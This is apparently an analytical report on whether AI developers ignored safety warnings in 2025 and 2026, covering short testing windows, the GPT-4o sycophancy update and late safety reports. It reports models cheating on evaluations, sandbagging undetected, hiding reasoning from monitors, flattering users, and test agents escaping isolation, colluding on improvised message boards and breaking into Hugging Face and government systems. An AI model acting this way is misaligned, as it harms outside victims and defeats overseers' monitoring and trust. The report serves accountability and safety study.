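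The formula also helps in judging OpenAI's reply about automation. Detection depends on the number of trials rather than the number of days, and a computer can run 5,000 trials in far less time than a team of people. If automation let OpenAI run as many trials in a week as it once ran in months, the shorter schedule need not have made those tests less likely to find a problem. But if the testers, or the software that grades the answers, notice only a fraction d of failures, the chance of missing the problem rises to (1 − pd)ⁿ.

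| Trials | Chance of missing it if graders notice every failure | Chance of missing it if graders notice one failure in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 74% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 61% |

Running 5,000 trials with a poor grader is no better than running 500 with a perfect one, so repeating an unsuitable test is a bad substitute for an expert who knows what to look for.

The choice of tasks also affects whether a short test catches cheating. At o3's average cheating rate of about 1 percent, 24 trials would miss the cheating 79 percent of the time. At the rate of about 21 percent that METR saw in the program-speed task, they would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. An evaluator with little time can partly compensate by knowing where a model is likely to misbehave, but that knowledge often comes from earlier, slower work.

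### GPT-4o's week of testing

OpenAI had faced a similar complaint a year before o3. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk evaluations into a single week to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. Some employees objected. Three people described the pressure anonymously. One of them said that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." Plaintiffs suing OpenAI over users' deaths have since cited the short testing schedule.

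A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, agreed that the schedule had been "squeezed" and was "just not the best way to do it," but said a week was enough to complete the tests. Lindsey Held, a company spokesperson, denied that OpenAI had cut corners. Held said the company had held back some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

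The party is weak evidence of avoidance. Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, so planning a party need not mean that anyone feared the tests. It does suggest that leaders regarded the evaluations as a formality. If everyone had already decided to launch, the evaluations could hardly have informed that decision.

OpenAI's preparations for a bad result are better evidence of what its leaders wanted to know. In April 2024 the preparedness representative agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs for several weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI would have had little reason to pay for this if it wanted to remain ignorant of the dangers.

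However, the account of the fallback plan comes from a representative of the team whose work was in question. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have limited time to analyse the results. The rush therefore affected the people who interpret the tests as well as those who run them, and automation helps less with reading and debating a report than with running tests.

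### The sycophancy update

The clearest case of a problem that OpenAI's tests missed came in April 2025, two weeks after the Financial Times report, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and the model became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI gave its account of what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

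OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

The update went through four kinds of review. Automated evaluations measured the model's personality and skills such as mathematics and coding. Safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users, though they also covered the model's answers to questions about suicide and health. Experts chatted with the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks." Finally, the company offered the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

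None of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had made this research part of the release process. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and several were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI weighed these vague doubts against good metrics and launched the update because the users who tried it liked it. The company later called this "the wrong call."

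The trial with users was especially unlikely to catch the model's flattery, because it recorded whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like being flattered. A longer trial of the same kind might have made OpenAI more confident without revealing the problem.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and give more weight to its experts' impressions.

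Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, also concluded in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company had not run the right tests. On the evidence so far, this looks like negligence. There was some suspicion of a problem and a test was feasible, but nobody seems to have cancelled one or discouraged staff from building it. OpenAI's admission that the tests were missing is more credible than its explanation of why, since a company would rather admit an oversight than a decision not to look.

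### How long do testers have now?

The time evaluators had for testing did not keep shrinking after o3. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, compiles the dates of this and other evaluations from system cards and evaluators' reports. The latest OpenAI model it lists is GPT-5.5, which SecureBio assessed for biological risks over eight days in April 2026.

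| Model | Release | Testers | Testing window | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Not specified | Up to six months | Financial Times, via Windows Central |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week | Washington Post, via Sun Journal |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
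| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days | miclchen |

These figures are only roughly comparable. The six months for GPT-4 may cover many testers working one after another, while the later figures mostly give the time one team spent on its part. A developer may also test a model for weeks before an outsider sees it. Still, the recent testing periods run about one to three weeks, which is too short for a danger that takes two months to find.

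Short testing windows are not unique to OpenAI. METR had about a week for most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, according to miclchen.

Access has improved in other ways. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a second version without the usual guardrails, and the model's unedited reasoning. Providing the final checkpoint addressed the earlier complaint about testing unfinished models. But METR (2026) could not produce a reliable measurement, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up.

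METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. More testing time might have helped METR design tasks that were harder to cheat on. But METR also wanted to know whether training was teaching models to evade OpenAI's monitoring. It said no ordinary evaluation before release could settle this, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

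OpenAI also had the legal right to block any METR conclusion that relied on confidential information. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed the conclusions, but warned readers not to regard the evaluation as formal oversight.

### When tests delayed or narrowed a release

Safety tests have sometimes delayed a launch. In summer 2025 OpenAI twice postponed its first open model in years, the second time without setting a new date. Sam Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, according to AINews' *OpenAI Delays Release of Its Open AI Model*. The delay put OpenAI at a disadvantage because competitors such as the Chinese company Moonshot were releasing strong open models.

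In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model could exploit security flaws as well as find them (MacRumors, 2026). It released a safer version more widely in June. Two months before the restriction, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. Anthropic had argued that pausing while less careful developers carried on could make the world less safe. The weaker commitment evidently did not stop the company from acting on an alarming result.

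OpenAI's delay of Astra is the better-documented case. When the company announced on 7 August 2026 that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for cyberattacks, it expanded its tests, slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI slowed down because it lacked evidence of safety, so Brundage's complaint about the burden of proof does not fit this case.

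The inquiry that followed was substantive. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. On that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of an operating system. OpenAI acknowledged that the security measures it had introduced that summer had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research."

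OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and initially restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. Astra also succeeded when testers told it to underperform on evaluations without being caught.

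*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that in late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. A sceptic might call a warning about its predecessor's hacking skill an advertisement, but that is harder to say of this decision. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) places the delay within a wider industry push to slow down until safety measures catch up.

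These cases refute the claim that developers never let a test interfere with a launch, but they are weaker evidence about earlier years because developers were under scrutiny in 2026. Most also concern cyberattacks, a danger that companies can measure fairly well and that threatens their own systems.

### What would turn haste into avoidance?

A shorter testing schedule becomes evidence of avoidance if someone dropped a test because of the result they expected. An email saying so would be the best proof. Without one, the choice of which tests to cut could still suggest avoidance. A company that is merely short of time should drop the slowest tests, whatever they are likely to find. Lack of time is a poor explanation if the company drops a quick test that its engineers expect the model to fail and keeps slower tests that the model will probably pass.

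The missing fine-tuning tests come closest to avoidance. OpenAI had promised them but reportedly ran them only on weaker models, not on the stronger ones, where a worrying result was more likely. But they were also among the most expensive tests, so haste and cost explain the gap at least as well as avoidance does. To show avoidance, an accuser would need to know who decided against the tests, what that person expected them to show, and whether OpenAI declined to run them even when it had time.

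OpenAI also openly narrowed its inquiry when it removed persuasion from its safety framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The new rule applied to every model, which makes it more like FedEx's general policy of leaving parcels unopened than the CarCo executive's order to stop an investigation. It may have been a bad policy, but a published, general rule is weak evidence that OpenAI was trying to avoid a result.

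The Washington Post's sources, and the Financial Times's sources as relayed by other outlets, describe leaders who wanted to launch quickly and gave testers too little time. None of them describes anyone cancelling a test for fear of what it would find. If the sources are right, the conduct may have been "reckless", a word one of the testers used.

The short testing is worse because it was repeated. The preparedness representative recalled that after GPT-4o the team said, "Let's not do it again," and OpenAI promised more time. Nine months after the Post published this, the Financial Times reported that testers had only days. By then OpenAI's leaders could not plausibly claim they hadn't been told about the problem. Sarch's proposal to let repeated reckless ignorance substitute for knowledge is still hard to apply, because neither newspaper's sources identified a catastrophic danger in GPT-4o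 or o3 that a longer window would have exposed. The danger that OpenAI admits missing was sycophancy, which another month of the same tests would probably not have revealed.

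## Were warnings about misbehaving AI agents set aside in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to work through a task on its own. OpenAI's staff had noticed related misconduct in late May, and a monitoring tool had raised an alarm two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI had run its tests and received warnings, so the complaint here is that it let the work continue.

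### What OpenAI's staff saw

Most of the public chronology comes from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. While trying to pass, they got around the controls isolating them from the internet and from one another, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into other companies' systems. Most of this activity came from an experimental model OpenAI never meant to release.

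The earliest known warning came around 26 May, during training. An internal team saw several cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. OpenAI does not name the team, and its chronology does not record whom the team told.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using an internal software service as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

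The agents' activity crashed that service on 4 July. Responders investigating the next day found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and later put a rebuilt version online. On 6 July OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

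OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders responsible for the 5 July response were unaware of the message board and of what the agents' communication meant. However, responders had identified a message board eight days earlier. Both statements can be true if the June finding never reached those leaders, but in that case the company lost a warning its own staff had already investigated.

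Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. A new internal alert followed on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI linked its own agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI was less critical, acknowledging that with hindsight "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response."

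### Did anyone avoid the warnings?

The May team and the June responders knew that agents were communicating without permission, and the May team had also seen them reach the internet. They may not have expected the later attack on another company, but someone could already have checked whether agents were escaping their isolation.

Other people at OpenAI may have known of the pattern. Several of its researchers told the outside investigators that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. According to a letter from Senator Richard Blumenthal, an OpenAI employee told Time magazine that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while." Both remarks became public after the break-in, so some of these employees may have learned of the earlier incidents only from the investigation.

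With modest effort, responders could have investigated further by pausing the run and reading what the agents were writing to each other. OpenAI also had software that scans agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but the company had concentrated on agents that write code for its staff and paid less attention to research runs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since the company has been improving its monitors with this incident in mind.

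The evidence of deliberate avoidance is much weaker. Responders investigated the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and no public account describes anyone cancelling an inquiry or telling the May team to keep quiet. Reporting the software flaw to its maker within a day created a record outside the company. OpenAI's message to Hugging Face on 17 July also suggests that it did not suspect its own agents, since it would otherwise have been unlikely to approach the victim as a worried customer.

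As for motive, pausing the evaluation would have delayed OpenAI's work, and the company restarted its cyber evaluations only two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. But ExploitGym was itself a form of safety inquiry, which OpenAI used to decide what safeguards its models needed. Someone who wanted to remain ignorant of the models' abilities would have had a reason to stop it.

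An innocent explanation is also plausible. OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it could take several specialist teams. A security responder who finds agents probing a network during a hacking test might reasonably think the test is just getting out of control. An alignment researcher, who studies whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, might have been more alarmed that agents were secretly cooperating.

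On the public evidence, OpenAI's staff saw the warnings and misjudged them. The on-call decision is closer to disregard than to willful blindness, because the staff knew that agents were misbehaving and let them continue. Whether the decision was reckless or only negligent depends on whether they recognised a serious danger to outsiders. Their messages from 27 June could help settle that question.

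If nobody told OpenAI's leaders about the message board, they did not avoid learning of it, but they still failed by running a company in which such news might not reach them. OpenAI comes close to admitting this by planning to define which kinds of misconduct staff must escalate and who may pause an experiment.

OpenAI now also expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On 27 June the evaluation had continued because nobody thought it had to stop. The new rule reverses the burden of proof that Brundage had complained about, at least for experiments inside the company.

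All of this relies heavily on OpenAI's own report, which the company published while facing legal demands from several states. CrowdStrike, the security firm that checked key findings, was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers. OpenAI is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signals.

### What could the outside investigators examine?

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

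The investigation was originally planned for two days at the end of July. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data they had been given, OpenAI invited them back twice in August and gave them more. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. This was too much to read in six days, so the investigators used AI agents for much of the analysis. They warned that these agents had made mistakes in it.

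OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It explained that agents first gained administrator access to the internal service on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. But nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did they have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
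- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the design of ExploitGym contribute to the misconduct? (OpenAI asked for this one.)

All seven questions concern the agents, not what OpenAI's staff knew. The May observation came before the period covered by the agreement. The June alert fell within that period, but the agreement excluded OpenAI's own investigation process, the effectiveness of its safeguards and its planned remedies. The best outside evidence about the incident therefore cannot show whether anyone set a warning aside.

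In late July, METR had proposed broader investigations of serious incidents, which independent researchers would lead or at least review in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would run the models themselves, interview staff and search training data for the origins of the misconduct. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. At OpenAI, METR's investigators could not run the main model, which the company said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers.

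OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, but not a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. METR said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR disclosed that it depends on good relations with developers and had worried that its conduct of the inquiry might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this had influenced some of its decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. Its praise for OpenAI's cooperation therefore deserves some caution. There is less reason to doubt its findings about the agents, such as that about 700 of them had joined the attack, because those findings were embarrassing to OpenAI.

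OpenAI disclosed the May observation and the June decision in its own report, published the same day as METR's, so the narrow scope is only weakly comparable to Pentalpha's withholding of information from its patent lawyer. However, OpenAI did keep outsiders from checking its account of how people had behaved.

### Questions from Congress and the states

Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, raised these limits in his letter to Sam Altman on 9 September. Citing the New York Times, Blumenthal (2026) wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only one week. METR's account broadly supports the claim that the data was limited, although the agreed period was longer than a week and OpenAI supplied more material when the investigators asked. Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had limited the period and whether it had refused any of the investigators' requests.

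His letter also pointed to another possible early warning. Outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had discovered this by June and cut off the agents' access. If they are right, people at OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in that agents were coordinating on the public internet. The decision of 27 June would then be harder to defend if the on-call staff knew too. Blumenthal asked when OpenAI had learned of such sites and why it had not disclosed the incidents, a silence that would be concealment if it was deliberate.

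Blumenthal also objected that OpenAI had released Astra despite knowing that it was harder to monitor. He cited safety researchers who feared that technical changes in Astra would make similar investigations harder in future. This worry is closer to strategic ignorance than anything in the June chronology, because a developer that builds less readable models will know less about what those models are doing. But OpenAI did not hide the problem, and if it made the changes to improve performance, the ignorance was a side effect it accepted rather than its aim.

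Blumenthal requested answers by 24 September, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any. But when two other senators, Josh Hawley and Chris Van Hollen, made separate inquiries on 10 September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans replied that the company had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). That reply does not address Blumenthal's questions, many of which concern what the investigations left out.

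Blumenthal asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches and what part it had played. OpenAI (2026) had already given a partial answer in its public disclosure of the incident, where it said the committee was overseeing the review. It is still unclear whether the committee had heard about the earlier signals before the break-in.

*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless". Hawley said that Altman declined an invitation to testify at a hearing on 30 September, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). METR's president, Chris Painter, did testify. Altman's absence proves little, because an executive whose company is under investigation has good legal reasons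 not to answer questions in public. The day before the hearing, a nonprofit had sued OpenAI over the incident, in a case the company calls "completely without merit."

State attorneys general may learn more, because they can demand internal documents. On 3 August, fifteen states led by Iowa accused OpenAI of an "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). The coalition did not say whether it believed OpenAI was unable to make them safe or had chosen not to. It also demanded that the company preserve all its records of the breach (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

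Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later. In announcing it, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight". This is an overstatement, because OpenAI detected the agents' activity in June but failed in how it responded.

One of Alabama's sixteen requests asks OpenAI to identify everyone who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The answer could reveal whether the May team took its observations to someone with the authority to act. But the request could also discourage employees from reporting problems if they expect their names to reach state investigators.

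California's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a wider investigation of cybersecurity risks, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Delaware, which approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring in 2025, has also subpoenaed the company, according to Baker's November report, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). The subpoenas could reveal the records of the June decision that METR had no mandate to examine, though a subpoena is not evidence of wrongdoing.

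### How long did the people affected wait to hear?

A victim has to wait for the company to notice what its agents have done and then to tell the people affected. A long delay before the company notices suggests poor monitoring, but if it notices and then stays silent for a long time, it may be concealing what happened.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. It told Hugging Face the same day, but by then Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion itself and contacted the FBI.

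An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable." The delay reflects poor monitoring if OpenAI found the breach only while searching old records in September, but if it knew in June or July, it kept the government uninformed for weeks.

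Anthropic had a similar problem in July, when its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The two-month figure covers both detection and reporting, so it does not show which step was slow.

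The false tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic described on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

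Anthropic responded more cautiously than OpenAI's on-call staff had in June, though it had the advantage of knowing what had happened at Hugging Face. A drawback of the suspension is that evaluators learn less about how an agent behaves on the internet if they never give it access.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, as Axios noted. This suggests that OpenAI's rivals had also been failing to catch such behaviour promptly. It looks more like negligence than avoidance, since nothing public suggests that anyone at these companies expected to find break-ins and chose not to check.

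### Had the companies asked for scrutiny?

Well before the break-in, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had invited an outside organization, METR, to look for this kind of misconduct. They gave it access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Some agents had escaped their test environments, invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

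This is good evidence against a general wish to remain ignorant, because a developer that feared what an evaluator might find could easily have declined. METR's findings still depended on what each company contributed, and xAI was not among the four.

The same report makes OpenAI's later conduct harder to excuse. METR published it on 19 May, about a week before OpenAI's internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. As a participant, OpenAI had every reason to know that agents sometimes break out of tests and hide what they did. Its leaders cannot plausibly claim that they could not have imagined such behaviour in June, even if they had not heard about that case.

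METR has since urged developers to keep systematic records of such incidents. With a record of the May observations, OpenAI's on-call staff could have seen on 27 June that agents had used a message board and reached the internet a month earlier.

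## Why were some safety reports late or missing?

Outsiders usually learn what a developer tested from its system card. A developer may test a model on time without publishing the results, so a late or missing card does not show that it skipped the tests, though critics often conclude that it did. If the developer did test on time, it knows what the tests found, and the complaint is about secrecy, which amounts to concealment if the tests revealed a hazard. A missing card is evidence of ignorance only if the developer tested the model after releasing it or never tested it.

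### The cases of 2025

| Model or document | Release or deadline | Safety report or framework published | Gap | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days | It did more testing before widening access |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days | The model was "experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No system card | None published | It was not a frontier model |
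| xAI's safety framework | 10 May (deadline) | 20 August | 102 days | None in public |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days | None in public |

OpenAI first offered deep research, a tool that browses the web and writes long reports, to subscribers paying $200 a month. It ran on an early version of o3, which was more capable than any model OpenAI had released. Brundage complained that the launch came without a system card or even a brief discussion of red teaming. *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary from the month of the launch, argued that this went against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments. OpenAI published the system card on the day it extended the tool to subscribers paying $20 a month (Willison, 2025).

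OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says the company completed rigorous safety testing, including evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, before the first launch, and did further human and automated testing for some risks before it widened access. If that is accurate, OpenAI had most of its results when the first customers got access but did not publish them for three weeks, and it learned the rest while those customers were already using the tool.

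Google gave a similar account of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 2 April 2025, eight days after the release, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had completed its internal evaluations before launch and that a model card was "forthcoming." In *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, Gülen (2025) reports that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, and that it holds back some safety findings for a separate audit. The "experimental" label delayed the report even though the public could already use the model and was exposed to its risks.

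When the card appeared, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome." Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon," so readers still could not see the results that mattered most for catastrophic risk. Google says it had tested the model in time, and no public evidence contradicts that claim about its internal tests.

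GPT-4.1 is harder to judge because OpenAI's explanation may apply to testing as well as publication. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would have no system card because it was "not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). When security researchers raised concerns about the model, OpenAI referred CyberScoop to its Preparedness Framework, which focuses on releases that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not already covered by existing safeguards, and to a 2023 statement that it would prioritise safety testing for models more powerful than the industry's frontier. Under these policies, OpenAI may have had no obligation to run its full set of tests on GPT-4.1, and it has not said in detail which ones it ran.

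The exemption makes sense for some dangers, such as weapon design. GPT-4.1 was unlikely to be better at this than the stronger o3, which OpenAI released two days later with a full system card. But a weaker model can still behave worse in other ways. Later that month, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model that was nearly a year old. Concentrating testing on the most powerful models is a poor way to find such problems.

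xAI provided the least information. A week after Grok 4's release, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that the company claimed to have evaluated the model internally but had given no details. The card that followed in August shows that xAI eventually had results. Six weeks is long enough to run many tests, however, so the card cannot establish that xAI had those results in July.

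xAI's framework was late by two different standards. Signatories of the Seoul commitments were supposed to publish frameworks by February 2025, and xAI's draft of that month consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The company then missed its own deadline of 10 May for a finished version, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported, citing a watchdog group called the Midas Project. A late framework need not mean that anyone skipped a test. Its absence mattered because xAI released Grok 4 before it had finished deciding which test results should stop a release.

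xAI (2025) published the finished framework on 20 August. It set a limit on dishonesty: xAI would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will say things it does not believe. About a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported this as a violation of the new policy. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater danger with coding agents, because they act on their own. Whoever is right, xAI had run the test and knew the score, so this looks like disregard rather than ignorance.

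### The letter to Google

On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, of breaking its promises. They signed PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to DeepMind's chief executive, which has since gained three more signatures. PauseAI campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, so it is not neutral, but the signatories came from more than ten parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. According to TIME, the letter said the release "sets a dangerous precedent." The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name its outside testers.

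PauseAI's background paper first objected to the delay, which it described as almost a month and a breach of the spirit of the Seoul commitments. The actual gap was 22 days. Its second complaint, about outside testing, is stronger. The signatories at Seoul had also promised to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing their models. Google's first card did not mention outside testers. An update on 28 April referred to "third party external testers" but did not name them, nor did further reports published by June.

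Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that Google said it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo rigorous checks by outside testers such as the UK AI Security Institute. But TIME reported that the institute received the model only after its release in March. Google published its own tests late, and at least one important outside test also began late. The late outside test left a modest gap in what Google could have known at launch. This doesn't show that Google wanted the gap, since a company that had completed internal tests may have thought outside ones could wait.

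### Does a missing report mean a missing test?

How much a missing report reveals depends on how often developers that do test their models fail to publish on time. Suppose that developers skip the tests for a fraction s of their models, and that a developer that skips them never has a report ready at launch. Developers that do test are still late a fraction q of the time. If a report is missing at launch, then:

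chance that the developer skipped the tests = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × q)

If the initial chance that a developer skipped tests is 10 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, and developers that test are late half the time, a missing report raises that chance to about 18 percent. If developers that test are late only 5 percent of the time, a missing report raises it to 69 percent.

In 2025 OpenAI, Google and xAI all released important models without a safety report, though OpenAI and Google said they had already done their testing. Missing reports were so common that year that they were only weak evidence that a company had skipped testing. A law requiring companies to publish by launch should make a missing report stronger evidence, because a company with its results ready would have little reason to break the law.

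### What changed when publication became a legal duty?

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers developers of "frontier models," which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Further training counts towards the total, including any that the developer adds to an earlier model. The strictest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

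These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years.

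Under this law, Google could not delay a report on a covered model by labeling the model "experimental". The law treats a model as deployed when the developer makes it available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer that says a model is "not a frontier model" is now also making a claim about computing power, which outsiders can rarely check because developers seldom publish the figure.

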